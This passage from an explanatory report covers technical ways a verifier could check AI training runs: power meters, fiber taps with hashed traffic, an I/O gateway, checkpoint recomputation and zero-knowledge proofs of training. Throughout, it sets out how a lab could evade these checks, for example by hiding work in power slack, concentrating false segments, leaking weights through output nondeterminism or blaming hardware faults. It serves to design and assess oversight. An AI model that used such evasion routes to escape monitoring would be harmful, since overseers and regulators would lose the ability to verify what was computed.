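hidden operations ≤ (declared operations × range of energy per declared operation + range of overhead energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation.

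Each range is the difference between the highest and lowest values the verifier must consider possible. If the declared work could plausibly use a lot of energy but actually uses little, the operator can use the difference for hidden work, which must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

Power readings can support a ledger but cannot replace it, because they can leave a large amount of computation undetected. Measurements on Nvidia A100 chips put the worst-case limit on hidden computation at 1.16 times what the machine could do at full speed in its declared number format, and a real schedule hid at least 0.41 times the machine's capacity. The hypothetical lab's H100s have a capacity of about 3.1 × 10^26 operations over 90 days. If the A100 results applied to them, such a schedule could hide 1.3 × 10^26 operations, which is above the legal threshold. With further restrictions,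 including letting the verifier re-run the declared work, the limit fell to 0.059 times capacity, or about 1.8 × 10^25 operations for this lab.

### Taps on the network cables

Network traffic reveals more about the work because it includes what goes into a model and what comes out, which is also why labs want to keep it secret. Cankaya's working paper describes how a verifier could check the traffic without reading it:

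1. A tap on the fiber-optic cable into a group of machines copies all the traffic that passes.
2. The tap computes a hash of each batch of traffic and sends the verifier only the hashes, with a signature. The verifier cannot reconstruct the traffic from them, but the lab cannot later substitute different data, because its hash would not match.
3. The cable to the verifier splits in two, so that the lab receives the same hashes. The lab recomputes them to make sure that the tap is not sending anything else.
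4. The lab stores the original traffic and keeps a manifest, which is a list of what each part contained.
5. At any later time, the verifier picks hashes at random and challenges the lab to produce the traffic behind them.
6. The lab enters that traffic into a secure evaluation environment, a set of computers inside the data center with no open connection to the outside. The lab, the verifier and a third party each rely on a different computer there. The computers compare the traffic with the hashes and the manifest, re-run the sampled work and check whether it followed the rules.
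7. If the computers agree, the environment releases a minimal result, such as the hashes of any suspicious traffic.

A lab that cannot produce matching data fails the challenge. If a re-run gives a different result, or the computers' results don't match each other, the two sides investigate, since a technical fault could be the cause.

Random sampling keeps the work manageable because the number of checks needed does not grow with the size of the cluster. With 300 checks, the verifier has about a 95 percent chance of catching a lab that misreports 1 percent of its records. If the lab misreports only 0.1 percent, the verifier needs 3,000 checks for the same chance. These figures assume that the verifier recognizes a false record whenever it checks one.

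The design does not require any chip that both sides trust. Both can inspect the optical splitters, which are essentially pieces of fused glass. Someone still has to guard the data center, examine the cables and make sure no information leaves by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks the whole system should cost less than 10 percent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent.

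Inference is easier to monitor this way than training. A few hundred chips can serve a model on their own, and the most informative traffic on the cables into that group is text. In a training run, machines all over the cluster exchange huge arrays of numbers. The verifier would have to either draw the boundary around the entire cluster or tap its internal cables, which carry so much data that the taps would probably have to sample it. The engineering company Amodo Design is studying whether optical splitters work on such fast links. Cankaya also lists the secure installation of the taps and their power supply as unsolved problems.

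### A gateway for all traffic in and out

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) specifies one part of such a system in more detail, a gateway through which all traffic between a data center and the outside world would pass. The team presented the design at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) but has not built the device.

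The gateway would hash the contents of the traffic and remove places where someone could hide a message. For example, it would overwrite connection numbers that a sender can choose freely, and release data on a fixed schedule so the timing can't carry a hidden message. The lab and the verifier would generate the random numbers it needs together, each committing to a value before learning the other's. Optical splitters would let both sides check what the gateway does.

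The cost estimates assume a data center with 100,000 chips of the H100's generation, each producing 2,000 tokens a second for customers. If every token travels in its own message of 200 bytes, the outgoing traffic is

100,000 × 2,000 × 200 bytes = 40 gigabytes per second.

The lab would have to store about 1,260 petabytes a year. The hard drives would cost roughly €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of the data center, and more efficient packaging could reduce the total by orders of magnitude. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

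The paper's only measured result is the speed of a Python simulation, about 39 megabits per second. The traffic in the cost estimate is roughly 8,000 times faster. Dedicated hardware should close much of that gap, since other researchers have built devices that clean traffic at 100 gigabits per second, and the German stock exchange already uses taps to record trading. Nobody has tested the complete gateway at full speed or against an attacker.

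Even if the gateway worked perfectly, a lab could leak information by hiding it in the slight differences that can occur between a model's answers to the same question. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 200,000 chips could send out up to 40 megabits per second this way, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the answers exactly reproducible would largely solve this.

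SSI has no customers to send answers to, so this leak matters less for it. But the design assumes that most traffic consists of such answers, and the gateway catches undeclared work only when the results leave the data center. If a lab trained a model and used it only on the same cluster, little might cross the boundary except researchers' commands and short summaries. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that catching hidden work when so little traffic leaves would take additional measures, such as taps inside the cluster.

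The gateway could be more useful against a lab that splits a run between two providers. The lab has to move the partly trained model to continue training it elsewhere. For a model with 600 billion parameters at two bytes each, the parameters alone take up 1.2 terabytes. A gateway at either data center would record the transfer, and the lab would have to explain it. The transfer would not prove that the run continued elsewhere, because labs also copy models for backup.

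### Installing the equipment when the lab rents

The methods are at different stages, and the verifier has to trust different parties in each.

| Method | Stage in late 2026 | What it can help establish | Who has to be honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip attestation | On the market | Genuine chips running known software | Chip maker |
| Telemetry classifier | Tested on machines with up to eight chips | Whether chips are training | Whoever collects the readings, usually the provider |
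| Current probe | Tested on one chip | Whether chips are training or doing undeclared work | Installers and guards |
| Building power meter | Simulated | Whether a large training run is under way | Installers and guards |
| Gateway with hashes | Designed; similar parts exist | Whether traffic matches the lab's account | Installers and guards |
| Taps inside the cluster | Open research problem | What a training run computed | Installers and guards |

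Someone has to enter the data center to install probes, meters and taps. A lab that rents its hardware cannot let a verifier do this, because the provider or its landlord controls the racks, power lines and network. Cankaya's design assumes that the inspected party owns and operates the hardware, so it does not cover rented clusters. Both the lab, which has the data, and the provider, which has the cables, would have to take part.

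The verifier could reasonably supply the equipment and have a contractor with no stake in either company install it while the provider's technicians watch. The lab would store its own traffic and answer the challenges. It could also encrypt the traffic before it reaches the provider's network, in which case the gateway would hash the encrypted version and the lab would keep the keys for later checks. Monitoring would then not give a rival such as Google any new insight into SSI's research, which removes one of the main objections to detailed verification in a competitor's data center.

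The need for the provider's consent brings back the conflict of interest, but in a weaker form. A provider that keeps the records can distort them without anyone noticing. If the verifier owns the meter, the provider can still refuse or delay its installation, but the verifier would notice. The more serious danger is that the provider shows the installers only some of the lab's machines, so the verifier would need to compare the number of chips on site with bills and delivery records. The hypothetical lab's 40,000 H100s would fill 5,000 servers of eight chips each, which is few enough for inspectors to count them all and then trace the cables of a random sample.

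A provider may also have good reasons to refuse, because a tap on a shared cable would copy other customers' traffic and a shared power meter would record their activity. The problem is smaller if the lab rents a separate hall with its own power supply and network. SSI's work on Google's shared TPU sites may be harder to separate from other customers' work.

A lab could ask for installation rights in its rental contract, but a provider with plenty of other customers could refuse. A law would be more reliable. Any right of entry it gave inspectors would have to cover every data center where the lab does its computing, since the lab's own offices contain none of these cables. The law would also have to let inspectors attach equipment, as well as read records and question staff.

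Measurement equipment should be easiest to install while technicians are still laying the cables. SSI expanded recently enough that some of its Vera Rubin systems may not be in place yet. Their operator could agree now to install separate power meters and optical splitters, even if nobody has finished the devices that would connect to them.

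## Proving that a declared training run took place as described

Power meters and network taps can show that a cluster was training something. A regulator may also want to know whether the lab trained the model it declared, using the declared data and number of steps. The lab could settle this by handing over its code, data and parameters, but those are the secrets it most wants to protect.

Two methods might make the handover unnecessary. One is recomputation, in which a trusted facility repeats small parts of the run and compares the results. The other is a zero-knowledge proof, which uses cryptography to show that the lab did a calculation correctly without revealing the numbers in it.

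### Committing to the run as it happens

Both methods need a record that the lab cannot rewrite later. Before training, the lab gives the verifier a hash of its program, its starting parameters and its training data in the order it will be used. During training, the lab regularly saves a checkpoint, which contains the current parameters and everything else needed to resume training, and sends the verifier a hash of it.

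The idea comes from "proof of learning", a 2021 technique that lets developers show they own a model by documenting how they trained it. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, adapted it to enforcing rules on large training runs. This is harder because a lab that has broken a rule, unlike a thief claiming to own a model, knows the true training history and may be willing to spend more on inventing a false one than the run itself cost.

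Shavit therefore suggested that every run start from random parameters generated in a known way from a short number called a seed. This stops a lab from passing off one long run as several short ones, because only the first of them would start from random parameters. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, from the same year, introduced the term "proof-of-training-data" for any procedure that convinces a verifier of which data produced a model. It also described how a developer can commit in advance to the seed that controls the random choices during training.

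### Re-running random segments

After the run, the verifier picks some pairs of consecutive checkpoints at random. For each pair, the lab loads the earlier checkpoint into the trusted facility, along with the program and data used to train from it to the later one, and the facility checks them against the hashes. The facility then repeats the training and compares the result with the later checkpoint. The verifier learns only whether they match.

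Suppose the hypothetical lab divides its 90-day run into 30,000 segments of about four minutes each, and 1 percent of them are false. As with the network records, a verifier who checks 300 segments at random has a probability of 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent, of finding at least one false segment.

These checks repeat 1 percent of the run, so a facility with 400 H100s could finish them in about 90 days. At the earlier price of $2 per chip-hour, they would cost $1.7 million. The lab would have to store 30,000 checkpoints. For a model with 600 billion parameters, the parameters alone would take up 36 petabytes across all the checkpoints. Dividing the run into 3,000 longer segments would cut the storage to a tenth, but 300 checks would then repeat 10 percent of the run.

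The odds of detection are much worse if the lab can concentrate its cheating. It might hide six extra days of training in a single segment by claiming that four minutes of work led from one checkpoint to the next, and 300 random checks would have only a 1 percent chance of picking that segment. The verifier can address this by requiring the lab to send each hash immediately, because six days without one would be noticeable. If the lab filled the gap with invented checkpoints, about 2,000 segments would be false, and the checks would almost certainly find one.

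Sampling cannot reliably detect a small change. If a lab trains on 29 trillion tokens, each segment contains nearly a billion. The lab could fill one segment with forbidden biological data and have a 99 percent chance of escaping the random checks. Recomputation is therefore better suited to verifying the size of a run than to ruling out particular data.

### When honest machines disagree

Chips round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0, because the 1 disappears in rounding, while 1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 1. A facility that repeats the work of 40,000 chips on 400 will add many numbers in a different order unless its software reproduces the original order. The resulting small differences grow with every training step.

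One solution is to accept any result close enough to the lab's checkpoint. But a margin wide enough for honest differences also leaves some room for cheating, and researchers have already fooled the original proof-of-learning checks with fake records. Shavit left it to future work to find a method that is both efficient and provably hard to fool. In 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed testing for code and data designed to deceive such a check as an open problem. The verifier does have an advantage because it can keep its tests secret until the lab has committed to its record.

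The alternative is to make training exactly repeatable. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) measured how much this slows training on eight H100s, using a model with 7 billion parameters. The slowdown was 1.6 percent when the model processed 2,048 tokens at a time and 8.2 percent at 8,192.

Even exactly repeatable software cannot prevent hardware faults. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite estimates that large clusters suffer one undetected error for every 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours. The 300 segments in the example contain 864,000 chip-hours, so the facility might encounter nine to 86 such errors even if the lab is honest. A single mismatch would therefore not prove cheating, and nobody yet has a reliable way to tell faults from deliberate changes that imitate them. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* warns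 that a cheater could blame malfunctions, while a verifier that treated every bug as a violation would soon destroy the agreement. It recommends testing the system beforehand to learn which false alarms are typical, and agreeing on how an investigation would proceed.

### Who would run a neutral facility

The lab's own cluster would be the cheapest place to re-run a segment, but the lab could rig it to return the expected result without doing the computation. Shavit instead proposed a "trusted cluster" of chips that both sides trust, with no outside connection that could leak the lab's secrets.

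Baker and colleagues say such clusters still need to be built. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates partial re-running in a mutually trusted data center as moderately feasible and puts it one to five years away. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) similarly estimates that states could have such a data center, along with monitoring hardware in ordinary data centers, within a few years if they made a serious effort.

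A US regulator checking a US AI lab has an easier task than two rival states checking each other, because the lab only needs to believe that the facility will keep its secrets and report honestly. A national laboratory that already runs classified computers would be a reasonable host, while a cloud company that wants the AI lab's business would not be neutral. The government would pay for the facility, and the AI lab could not choose or dismiss the facility's staff.

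The facility also needs the right hardware. Different makes of chip round differently, so checking SSI's work on TPUs would probably require TPUs, which Google designs. Using another company's chips would avoid the conflict of interest but bring back the numerical differences.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software meant to reduce the overhead of keeping training records. After every update, the software multiplies the model's parameters by a fixed set of numbers and hashes the result to produce a small fingerprint of the model. A cheater would have to alter many parameters to leave the fingerprint unchanged, and occasional re-runs would then be likely to expose the change. Liu and Sharma tested the software on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For a 2-billion-parameter model, it increased training time by at most 19 percent and memory use by at most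 11 percent.

The system was designed to make published research more trustworthy, and its practical version assumes that the developer cannot break into a disguised program running on its own machine. That assumption is less likely to hold for a well-funded lab. The system also supports verifiers who have either the model and its training data or only the finished model, but SSI publishes neither its models nor its training data.

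### What a zero-knowledge proof does

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need for a facility that handles the lab's secrets. The lab would prove a statement such as "this program, applied to these parameters and this data, produced these new parameters", while the verifier would see only hashes of the program, the data and both sets of parameters.

The lab first rewrites the calculation as a long list of equations and commits to every intermediate value. The verifier then issues random challenges that only a correct calculation is likely to pass. For example, to check that one table of numbers is the product of two others, the verifier can multiply both sides by the same random list of numbers and compare the results. This takes far less work than repeating the multiplication, and a wrong table almost always gives a different answer. Further cryptography lets the lab answer such challenges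 without revealing the tables.

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) presented Kaizen, a system that proves a developer correctly trained a committed model on a committed dataset. Such proofs require a lot of computation, however. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) found that having a trusted auditor repeat the training was about 220 times more efficient than a zero-knowledge proof for a network with 10 million parameters. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), the proofs also usually show that the developer followed a public algorithm, so they don't help a lab that keeps its algorithm secret.

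More recent measurements are not much more encouraging. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) timed a system that proves single steps of fine-tuning in which only a small add-on to the model changes. For a 7-billion-parameter model and 2,048 tokens, each proof took 253 seconds, about 11,000 times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, proving every step of a 90-day run on the same machines would take around 2,700 years.

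### A proposal for frontier training runs

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that the overhead comes from the design of earlier systems and that a different design could avoid it. Under their plan, the lab would prove only the steps that an auditor picked at random. It would rerun each of these steps on its own chips, then prove that a random sample of the results was correct and matched the hashes it published during training. If 1 percent of the entries in a table of results were wrong, a random sample of 4,605 entries would have about a 10^−20 chance of missing every error.

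The proofs would also match the chips' rounding. Earlier systems convert the model to exact whole-number arithmetic, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed.

The lab would produce three kinds of proof:

- a first proof, before the main run, that the committed program really works on the cluster as described;
- proofs of randomly chosen steps during or after training;
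- proofs that the run stays within limits declared in advance, such as a maximum number of FLOP.

The last kind would be particularly useful for the hypothetical lab. The count is calculated from the model's shape and the number of steps and does not depend on utilization, so it could show whether the run took 9.8 × 10^25 or 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think checks costing $15,000 to $25,000 could be enough to verify such a limit, because a larger model, more data or extra steps would each leave an obvious mismatch. The auditor would still need a network tap or a signed record from the network hardware. Without such outside evidence, the lab could publish consistent hashes for a run that never happened.

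Most of the proposal's figures are projections for a model the size of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and a $100 million training budget.

| Quantity | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown from exactly repeatable training | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter model |
| Slowdown from hashing during training | 0.5–1.5% | Projected |
| Total slowdown | About 2–10% | Projected from the two rows above |
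| Proof of one complete training step | 7 hours on 1,024 chips, about $14,000 | Projected |
| All proofs for one run | About $326,000 | Projected |
| Time until a deployable proof of concept | About 36 months | Projected |

The proofs cost little because they check little of the run. The $326,000 would pay for complete proofs of 10 steps out of 100,000, plus thousands of narrower checks. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues calculate that if 1 percent of the run's steps were false, checking 1,000 steps would have only about a 0.004 percent chance of missing them all. Complete proofs of all 1,000 steps would cost about $14 million, or 14 percent of the training budget. If only one step in the run were false, those proofs would have a 1 percent chance of catching it.

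The proposal lists thirteen open problems. The riskiest is producing a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the backward pass of training, for a full language model in the chips' own arithmetic, which nobody has done. The first target is a model with just one million parameters, and failure there would mean redesigning the protocol. Other problems include building a fast enough network tap and matching the data on the cables to the lab's calculations. The 36-month schedule, which would end in mid-2029, assumes coordinated progress on these problems. It is shorter than the six to ten years the proposal allows for custom verification chips, but it is the proposal's own estimate and deserves some skepticism.

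The design is also limited to dense pre-training, in which the model uses all its parameters for every token. It does not yet cover reinforcement learning, runs spread over several data centers, or models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. At least one of these applies to many leading models, so even a finished system might not cover SSI's runs.

The proposal has drawn little published response so far. The closest to one is from Xia and colleagues, who describe it as a research agenda and a blueprint, and cite it under a more cautious title that begins "Proposals and challenges". They agree that a lab could commit to its work first and prove samples of it later, but are unsure how far the overhead of continuous commitment can be reduced. They cite a working system that does something similar for fine-tuning, using trusted hardware instead of proofs, and slows training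 by 11 to 36 percent. That makes the projected 2 to 10 percent look optimistic, though the two designs differ.

For now, recomputation is the more practical choice. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* also proposes using it first and replacing it with zero-knowledge proofs if they become viable.

### Runs that the lab did not declare

Both methods start from a run the lab has declared. Shavit acknowledges that publishing hashed records would not prove that a company had trained no other models. A zero-knowledge proof has the same limit, because its running total of FLOP covers only the declared run. A lab could prove that one model stayed below 10^26 FLOP while training a larger one in another building.

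Even a flawless proof of the main run would leave other chip-hours on the same cluster unverified. In the ledger example, that run took up 70 percent of the hypothetical lab's chip-hours, so the ledger audit would have to cover the remaining 8.6 million a month.

Some of the remaining machines could be checked without examining each job. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, a 2026 conference paper, describes a property that ordinary inference has and frontier training necessarily lacks. A data center could prove that its workloads had this property, showing that it was not training a frontier model while keeping the rest of its work private. SSI has no customers, but its provider could use such a proof for machines it rents to others.

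To find training runs on undeclared machines, Shavit proposed a directory of who owns every advanced chip, and firmware that occasionally saves a hash of the parameters in the chip's memory. An inspector could then choose chips at random and ask the lab to explain any hashes found on them. Because large runs leave traces on many chips, examining only about 60 chips a year would give the inspector a 90 percent chance of catching a run hidden among 100,000 chips, if the run was at least twice as large as a threshold of about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP.

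The directory would list the machines SSI uses under their owners' names, so a verifier would still need the providers' records of who rents each group of chips. Those records would need the same outside checks as in a ledger audit.

### Correct training and safe models

A lab can follow its declared procedure and still end up with a dangerous model. The verifier in Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' protocol never tests how well the model performs or whether it would help someone build a weapon. Baker and colleagues also distinguish between checking that a rule was followed and judging whether the rule works. Even if a verifier can confirm that a run stayed below a certain number of operations, someone still has to work out whether that limit reduces the risk.

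A valid proof can also mislead users about the model. Xia and colleagues describe an attack in which a provider chooses parameters that make a nominally large model behave like a much smaller one, while the proof that the model ran correctly remains valid.

A zero-knowledge proof can also cover a test of the finished model. According to Xia and colleagues, one system proves that a committed model reaches a claimed level of performance on inputs chosen by an auditor, and the computation this requires does not depend on how long the training took. For a 13-billion-parameter model, proving the main calculations for one 512-token input took 131 seconds. This could let SSI prove a result on a safety test without releasing its model, but an outsider would still have to choose a test that measures the right danger.
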